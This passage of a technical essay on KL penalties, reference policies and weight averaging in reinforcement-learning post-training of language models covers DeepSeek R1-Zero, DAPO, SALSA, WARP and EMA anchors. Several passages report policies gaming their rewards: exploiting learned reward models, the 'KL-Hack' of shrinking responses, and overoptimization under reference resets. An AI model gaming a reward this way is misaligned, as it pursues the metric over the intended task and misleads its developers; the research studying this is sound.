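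Developers using replay must also decide how much weight to give each kind of old material. OpenAI used one coefficient for the whole corpus, even though its tests showed that some benchmarks needed more protection than others. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) adds replay to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and adjusts these weights during training. It uses recent progress on each objective to shift weight from those that have stopped improving to those that are doing badly or fluctuating. The paper reports that two image-and-text models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, kept their general abilities and became better at reasoning.

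Adding general data does not always help. *CapTrack* (2026) measures forgetting separately for what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well it keeps to required formats. It compares post-training on legal text with post-training on Tülu 3's broad collection of instructions and preferences. The broad data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, slightly worse instruction following and worse refusals, but it also made models less sensitive to how a prompt was phrased and output formats more reliable. Removing general data from the legal mixture also had mixed effects, and the paper concludes that changing the data is not a reliable remedy by itself.

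These were post-training data, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's experience with pretraining text. A varied collection of instructions can still be very different from the data from which the model first learned a given skill. Web text from the original corpus matches the base model's training data, but for the same reason, training on it also preserves behavior that developers would prefer the model to unlearn.

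## Reinforcement learning that starts from the base model

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from fine-tuned weights, even in the runs that used GPT-3 as the reference policy. Since 2025, many developers training models to reason have skipped supervised fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning from the base model, an approach that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls "zero RL training". The base model is then the initial policy, and it is also the reference policy if the objective includes a KL penalty.

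When reinforcement learning starts from the base model, there is no supervised fine-tuning for the penalty to undo. However, the model has to learn the format from the reward as well as improve its answers, and both changes increase the penalty.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token), with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems.

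Each problem went into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, with each part inside its own tags. Half the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the model's program passed test cases, and half on whether the reasoning was inside the right tags.

The template reduces the KL penalty for learning the format. The penalty compares the policy and the reference on the same prompt, so if the template already makes the base model answer, answering adds little divergence. R1-Zero's KL coefficient was also only 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. If the base model used the required format only one time in a million even with the template, a policy that always used it would diverge by at least 13.8 nats, which amounts to a penalty of 0.014 points of reward. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard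 deviation within each group. For a right-or-wrong reward, that standard deviation is at most one half, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty.

R1-Zero's developers used the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as the reference policy for only the first 400 of 10,400 training steps. They replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that thousands of steps can take a policy far from its original reference, and that replacing the reference balances room for exploration against stability. R1-Zero is therefore evidence about starting reinforcement learning from a base model, but it provides hardly any evidence about keeping the policy close to that model throughout training.

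A fixed reference would have been a particular problem for long reasoning. If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, the total over a 10,000-token response is 500 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 10 points, when a correct answer earns one. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's penalty, which accumulates over the response in this way, may discourage longer responses. GRPO adds its KL term to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward at each token.

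*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that a majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

### What the reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing may come from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so a correct solution that mixed languages received the same reward as one in a single language.

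The base model is probably only part of the explanation for the language mixing. The developers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose language consistency gradually worsened during training. A reward for the share of words in the right language kept consistency stable, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in programming. Language mixing can therefore grow during reinforcement learning, and a β of 0.001 would do little to prevent it. Replacing the reference offers even less protection, because each new reference includes the drift up to that point.

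For their main model, R1, the developers added a small supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of prompts and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote these in a more conversational style. The developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the rewritten solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with the language reward included.

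R1's second supervised stage was much larger. The developers returned to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems, mostly sampled from the model they had just trained, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. The table shows results at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

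| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

The small supervised stage produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the limited number of examples. R1 eventually passed R1-Zero on AIME but remained nine points behind on CNMO and four behind on GPQA Diamond. We would expect this if demonstrations restrict a model's reasoning, but other differences between the models could also explain the results. They had different training data and rewards, and late in its run R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens,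 twice the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning.

R1 does not show the effect of a fixed SFT reference either, because its first round of reinforcement learning used the same β as R1-Zero and replaced the reference just as often.

### Why checkable answers made this workable

A policy that starts from a base model changes a lot during reinforcement learning. At first it may continue the question instead of answering it, and by the end it may write thousands of tokens of unusual reasoning. A reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary assistant responses could score both kinds of output inaccurately, while a program that compares the final answer with a known one works equally well throughout training.

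In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this difference to argue for removing the KL penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on some responses, but a rule-based check doesn't have this limit, so they see no need to keep the policy close to the reference. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation, and they suggest it may improve performance.

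DeepSeek's experience supports the first part of the argument. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. When they used a learned reward for helpfulness, in one case the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

A check has its own limitations. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. The developers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A correct final answer also does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound or, as the language mixing shows, readable.

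The base model must also succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of that size includes at least one correct answer 93% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested six base models on MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem, and judged that all six found correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

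### Base models that already answer questions

Some base models need little training in how to answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave six base models 500 MATH questions with no template, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a "nearly pure base model". It answered more often with a template.

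For the Qwen2.5-Math models, templates did harm. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining text included questions joined to their answers, because Qwen2.5-Math's developers used data from chat models during pretraining. They describe such base models as already "SFT-like".

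This makes some of the gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they are. With a suitable set of training questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 40% whichever template it used. It gained about 32 points with R1-Zero's template but only 7 with the question alone, so most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at mathematics, improved very little under reinforcement learning until it had more pretraining on mathematics.

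A base anchor also differs less from an SFT anchor when the base model already answers questions. Zhou's experiments with selective anchoring used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that answered every question without a template. His base-model reference therefore probably added little penalty for learning to answer, and his results may not apply to a base model that usually continues the text instead. Even DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned indirectly from assistants. Its developers say they did not intentionally add synthetic data, but they found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages they used.

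R1-Zero is also known for learning to stop and reconsider its work, which its developers called an "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already did this before reinforcement learning. They attribute part of the growth in response length during this kind of training to a flaw in GRPO. It divides each response's loss by its length, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, wrong answers became much shorter.

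### Training without a reference

*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty for a different reason. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its initial distribution. This argument is incomplete, because not all of the drift is necessarily useful. It makes more sense when combined with the point about checkable answers, since a correct answer is still correct however far the policy has moved.

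DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B from its base version without a reference policy and reached 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and a new reference every 400 steps, and DAPO needed half as many training steps. But DAPO also made several other changes. Its published breakdown credits those changes with the improvement from 30% with ordinary GRPO, and doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. The result shows that training can work well without a reference, but not that removing the reference helped.

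In early runs for DAPO, the model's outputs quickly became nearly identical. GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule, which usually limits an increase in a token's probability to 20% of its previous value, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has almost no effective limit. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, which helped keep the outputs varied, as people often expect an anchor to do. The limit applies to each batch of responses, so it slows changes to the policy but doesn't tie it to its starting point.

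*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues also removed it, setting β = 0 throughout, and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs.

In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows a GRPO run that started from the base version of OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward climbed over about a million responses. The KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert calls a healthy shape. This fits the finding that training a policy on its own responses tends to limit drift, but we cannot tell what a penalty would have changed without a comparable run that used one.

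### The case for keeping an anchor

Some 2025 papers kept the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which covers a range of open base models, includes it in the training objective. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a run on a small image-and-text model with β = 0.04, 40 times R1-Zero's value.

The best argument for keeping a reference policy is that a correctness check does not measure everything worth preserving. It does not detect R1-Zero's language mixing, for example, or the narrowing range of correct solutions that shows up in pass@k. In Zhou's experiments, a penalty towards the base model reduced this narrowing but slightly lowered pass@1.

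Lambert reports a similar trade-off from TMax, a 2026 method he helped develop for training agents to work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version used no penalty (β = 0). A developer who mainly wants the highest score from one attempt would probably make the same choice. The penalty is more useful to a developer who samples many answers or cares about qualities that the check doesn't measure.

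According to Lambert, other open models of 2026 were also trained without a KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the training methods for Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Not all of these runs start from a base model, so the change affects SFT references too. The open training code from Lambert's own group still applies the penalty by default, with a β of 0.05.

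These developers still limit drift, but they measure it from the policy that generated the responses. The software that generates text and the software that updates the weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In long tasks, the weights may also change before a response is finished. The model then trains on responses that no longer match its current behaviour. In TMax, the resulting instability grew once tasks exceeded 10 turns and did not appear in tasks with fewer than five. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 handle the mismatch by ignoring tokens whose two probabilities differ too much.

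Limiting this kind of drift stabilises training but cannot preserve the properties of a base or SFT model, because the policy is always compared with a recent version of itself. Protecting older abilities requires another method, such as the choice of training prompts or a supervised term like the one in Kimi K2.

### What carries over to learned rewards

Much of this could apply to RLHF with a learned reward. A template can make a base model answer without demonstrations, and a separate rule-based reward can teach it the format. Training on the policy's own responses should still limit forgetting. But the main reason for dropping the reference policy does not apply, because a learned reward is reliable only on some responses.

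If a check is always right, a very small β only makes correct answers more dominant, but if a reward model slightly overrates one of two equally good responses, the same β can make the other almost disappear. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy every few hundred steps does not solve this, because what matters is the policy's distance from the responses that the reward model learned to score, and the recent copy may already be far from them.

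DeepSeek used learned rewards much more cautiously than it used checks. R1's final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. By then the model had been through supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, so R1 is not evidence that a learned reward can replace the supervised stage. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it an open challenge to scale up pure reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

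## Combining, averaging and replacing references

A developer who wants to keep something of both models can penalise the policy for moving away from either. Let β be the total strength of the two penalties and w the base model's share of it. The penalty is then

β · [ w · KL(π ‖ π_base) + (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) ].

Both divergences average over the policy's own responses, so we can put the two references under one logarithm:

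β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_base(y)^w · π_SFT(y)^(1−w) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Over all responses it adds up to some total F, which is below one unless the models agree exactly. Dividing by F gives a proper distribution, π_mix, and the penalty becomes

β · KL(π ‖ π_mix) − β · log F.

F does not depend on the policy, so the two penalties have the same effect as a single penalty towards π_mix. The optimum is the usual tilted policy with π_mix as its reference.

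### The compromise in the four-response example

With equal weights, the geometric means in the four-response example are 0.245 for the good answer A, 0.071 for the good answer B, 0.130 for the padded answer C and 0.087 for the non-answer D. Dividing each by their sum, 0.533, gives a combined anchor with probabilities of 0.46, 0.13, 0.24 and 0.16. The table shows the optimal policy at a total β of 0.5 as the base model's share of the penalty rises.

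| Base model's share | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT anchor) | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 1 (base anchor) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

With equal shares, A is about 3.5 times as likely as B, compared with 12 times under the SFT anchor alone. The policy fails to answer 0.5% of the time, compared with 6% under the base anchor alone. Its average reward is slightly higher than with either anchor alone, because a response is common under the geometric mean only if both models give it a reasonable probability. The base model rarely pads and the SFT model rarely fails to answer, so combining them limits both faults.

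The compromise does not restore the even split between A and B, and it produces non-answers 18 times as often as the policy with the SFT anchor. It also does not correct faults that the two models share, such as a popular misconception. It only partly restores the probability of responses that supervised fine-tuning has nearly eliminated. If the base model gives a response 1% of the time and the SFT model gives it one time in a million, the geometric mean is one in 10,000 before normalisation.

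Using two penalties also changes what a given KL target means. In the example, no policy can bring the average of the two divergences below −ln F, which is 0.63 nats. A controller with a lower target would keep raising β until the reward had almost no influence.

### Theory for several references

In *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove the geometric-mean result for any number of references and describe it as the first exact solution. In 2024, Le and colleagues had used an approximation that replaced the geometric mean with a weighted harmonic mean.

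Aminian and colleagues also study how much an imperfect reward model worsens the policy. They compare the policy that is optimal for a reward learned from n comparisons with the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The gap in the penalised objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and the gap in true reward alone shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Halving the bound on the true-reward gap therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

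The proofs assume that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, and that the true reward function belongs to a finite set of candidates. They also need a coverage condition, under which no policy within the permitted KL distance makes any response more than C times as likely as the combined reference does. The analysed algorithm samples both responses in every comparison from the combined reference.

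The last condition is hard to meet because developers usually collect comparisons from SFT models, and sampling from π_mix is awkward. Taking the geometric mean of the two next-token distributions and renormalising at each token gives a different distribution over whole responses from π_mix, because the normalising factor depends on the text so far.

The constants are also large. If R is the maximum reward, m the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure, the bound on the gap in the penalised objective is

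(C/β) · 128 · exp(4R) · R² · ln(m/δ) / n.

With a maximum reward of 1, two candidate functions, 95% confidence, C at its minimum of 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the bound falls below one point of reward only after about 1.3 million comparisons. The result is therefore more useful for its rates than as a guide to how much data to collect.

With forward KL, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average of the two distributions instead of their geometric mean. Penalising KL(π_base ‖ π) and KL(π_SFT ‖ π) together has the same effect as one forward penalty towards that average. Aminian and colleagues point out that the geometric mean covers only responses that every reference can produce, while the average covers responses that any of them can. The response with probabilities of 1% and one in a million under the two models has an average probability of 0.5%, 50 times its unnormalised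 geometric mean.

The average also keeps more of each model's faults. In the four-response example, the average probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.075, 0.195 and 0.38, and the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.5 changes them to about 0.69, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.08. A developer who adds the base model to recover lost variety might prefer forward KL, but only if the reward or the prompt template reliably prevents non-answers. The guarantees are also weaker, because both gaps shrink only as 1/√n.

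### An average of SFT models

In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tested a pair of reverse-KL penalties on Mistral-7B, using as references two SFT models trained on the same data with different random seeds. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting policy's answers with those of ordinary PPO on two benchmarks. With ties counted as half a win, the policy with two penalties won 48.4% of comparisons on one benchmark and 47.2% on the other. Most comparisons were ties, and chance could explain both deficits, so the second penalty brought no visible benefit. There is little reason to expect much from two references that differ only in their random seed, and the result is weak evidence about pairing an SFT model with a base model.

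SALSA averages the weights of the two SFT models into a single network. PPO starts from one of the SFT models, and the penalty measures the policy's distance from the average. On Arena-Hard, SALSA's win rate over ordinary PPO was 54.0% for Llama2-7B (102 wins, 62 losses and 335 ties) and 54.4% for Mistral-7B. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the Llama model's win rate was only 50.8%.

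The comparison has a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO beat its own SFT model only 50.6% of the time on Arena-Hard with Llama. The two methods also used very different penalties, with a best β of 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA. PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, so part of SALSA's advantage may be that it can use a weaker penalty. In Liu and colleagues' DPO experiments, the best β instead rose from 0.01 to 1.0 when they gave Mistral a stronger reference from the same family.

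It is unclear why averaging weights worked better than adding penalties. If a model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) changed linearly with its weights, averaging two models' weights would average their logits. That would give the geometric mean of their next-token distributions, which is close to what two penalties do. The difference must come from the network's nonlinearity, from tuning or from chance. Chegini and colleagues found that an averaged model earned more reward than either of the two models that were averaged, before any reinforcement learning.

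Another of their results bears more directly on the choice between a base and an SFT reference. When they started PPO from one SFT model and used the other alone as the reference, the win rate over ordinary PPO fell to 43.1%. The two SFT models differed only in their training seed, so a reference can apparently do harm just because it is not the model the policy started from.

They also found that SALSA failed when β was large, because the policy's responses shrank towards zero length. The reference differs from the initial policy, so the policy can reduce the penalty from the start by writing less. They call this the KL-Hack. A policy that starts from the SFT model and is anchored to the base model has the same incentive, probably a stronger one, because the base and SFT models differ much more than two SFT models do.

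### Averaging after training

Developers can also leave training as it is and average the weights afterwards. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a model from before RLHF and the same model after it, and formed

(1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after.

Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning. They mostly used rejection sampling rather than PPO, generating 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeating the process. As reward rose during training, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell. They then compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank updates and distillation from the earlier model. Nearly all of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward, and averaging generally gave the best balance between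 the two.

They also tested replaying pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does. With up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too few of the model's abilities, because even the largest amount was about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. In separate PPO runs with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a better trade-off.

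The best ratio differs between layers. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both reward and benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with separate ratios for three groups of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO model, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. On a second model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. They recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. Surprisingly, this did not reduce reward. That result would be easier to explain if α were the share of the earlier model.

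The tilted policy helps to explain what averaging does. Suppose again that averaging weights amounts to taking a geometric mean of the two distributions. Combining the reference with its tilted policy then gives

π_ref(y)^(1−α) · [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ]^α = π_ref(y) · exp( α · r(y)/β ),

before normalisation. This is the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/α, so averaging resembles training with a stronger penalty. In the four-response example, the midpoint between the SFT model and the policy trained from it at β = 0.25 is the policy for β = 0.5. It still prefers A to B by 12 to 1.

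Averaging beats a larger β, which suggests that it does more than strengthen the penalty. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the training prompts, while moving the weights back affects the model's behaviour on every prompt. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, that the two models rely on partly different features and the average can use both.

The same calculation suggests a way to bring in the base model without a second reference during training. In the example, averaging the base model equally with the SFT-anchored policy for β = 0.25 gives exactly the two-anchor policy in the middle row of the table. This holds for averaging distributions, but it is doubtful for averaging weights, because the base model is further from the trained policy than the SFT model is, and the linear approximation gets worse with distance. Lin and colleagues did not test this, because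 they averaged with the instruction-tuned model.

### An anchor that follows the policy

A moving average can replace the fixed reference during training. After each update, or every few updates, the code sets

anchor weights ← η · anchor weights + (1 − η) · policy weights,

with η slightly below one. The anchor begins as the initial policy and follows it at a distance. This needs no more memory than a fixed reference, because the new anchor overwrites the old one.

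Two methods from 2024 brought this idea to RLHF. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) argue that a penalty towards the supervised model prevents forgetting but makes it harder to increase reward. WARP uses a moving-average anchor and merges policies in weight space at three stages. TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference during DPO. Liu and colleagues cite its finding that these updates improve DPO's results, which fits their concern that an SFT reference limits improvement.

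Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compared a fixed anchor with a moving one when training the base version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine. The fixed anchor was therefore a pretrained base model. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 5.9% before training, 31.2% after GRPO with the fixed anchor and 34.8% with the moving one.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's solutions. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 43.0% to 50.3% with GRPO and to 52.8% with their method. The model was also more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts with their method than with GRPO, so the moving anchor did not raise single-attempt accuracy by narrowing the range of the model's solutions.

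In the search experiment, the method of estimating the KL divergence mattered more than moving the anchor. GRPO normally estimates it from the one token the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba instead calculated it exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and sampled only the rest. With the moving anchor, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3% under forward KL and to 36.4% under reverse KL. They also found that training collapsed without some KL penalty when they updated all the weights, although other developers have dropped the penalty altogether.

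WARP did badly in the same comparison, reaching 10.6%. Zhang and Ba blame its sequence-level penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it. GRPO's token-level penalty penalizes each token only for its own divergence, which makes a large difference in long responses. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because PPO's penalty usually accumulates over the response too, and PPO reached 30.3%. The comparison also tested WARP in a setting far from the preference training it was designed for.

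The anchor that Zhang and Ba recommend moves slowly, with η = 0.99 and an update every ten steps. After 500 steps, the starting weights still make up 61% of the anchor. Their results are therefore better evidence for gradually loosening the tie to the base model than for removing it.

### Small measured drift, large total drift

Some methods instead reset models abruptly. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, much as R1-Zero's developers did. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the reference fixed. It periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of the policy's own weights, then restarts the average from the initial model. Lin and colleagues tested Elastic Reset's averaging method and found that averaging once at the end of training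 gave a better trade-off.

Resetting the reference weakens the penalty even if β stays the same. Suppose that training reaches its optimum, the optimal policy becomes the new reference, and training begins again with the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ),

where π₀ is the original reference. A single run with a coefficient of β/k would give the same policy. Ten rounds therefore allow as much drift as a penalty one tenth as strong.

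The KL divergence logged during training does not show this, because it restarts from zero at each reset. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model overrates the first by 0.1 points. With β = 0.5 and a reset after every round, the policy changes as follows.

| Rounds | Share of the overrated answer | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
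|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 26 | 99.5% | 0.0001 | 0.66 |

Resetting the reference lets a small error in the reward almost eliminate the other answer, whereas a fixed reference would have kept the overrated answer at 55%. Meanwhile, the reported divergence falls towards zero, and all 26 reported values add up to only about 0.05 nats. R1-Zero's training had the same number of periods between resets. Real rounds usually end before the policy reaches its optimum, so the drift is slower than in the table, but it still accumulates. A moving average has the same effect continuously, since the reported divergence measures only how far the average lags behind the policy.

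A small divergence from a recent reference does not protect against overoptimization, because many small steps can take the policy far from the reward model's training data. This drift is less dangerous when a program checks the answers, as in Zhang and Ba's experiments, so their gains are weak evidence that updating the reference during training is safe with a learned reward.

Developers who replace the reference during RLHF can still periodically measure the policy's divergence from the original base and SFT models on a sample of responses, without using either model in the penalty. They can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each reset. Elastic Reset avoids much of the problem because each reset moves the policy back towards the initial model and the penalty always uses the same reference.
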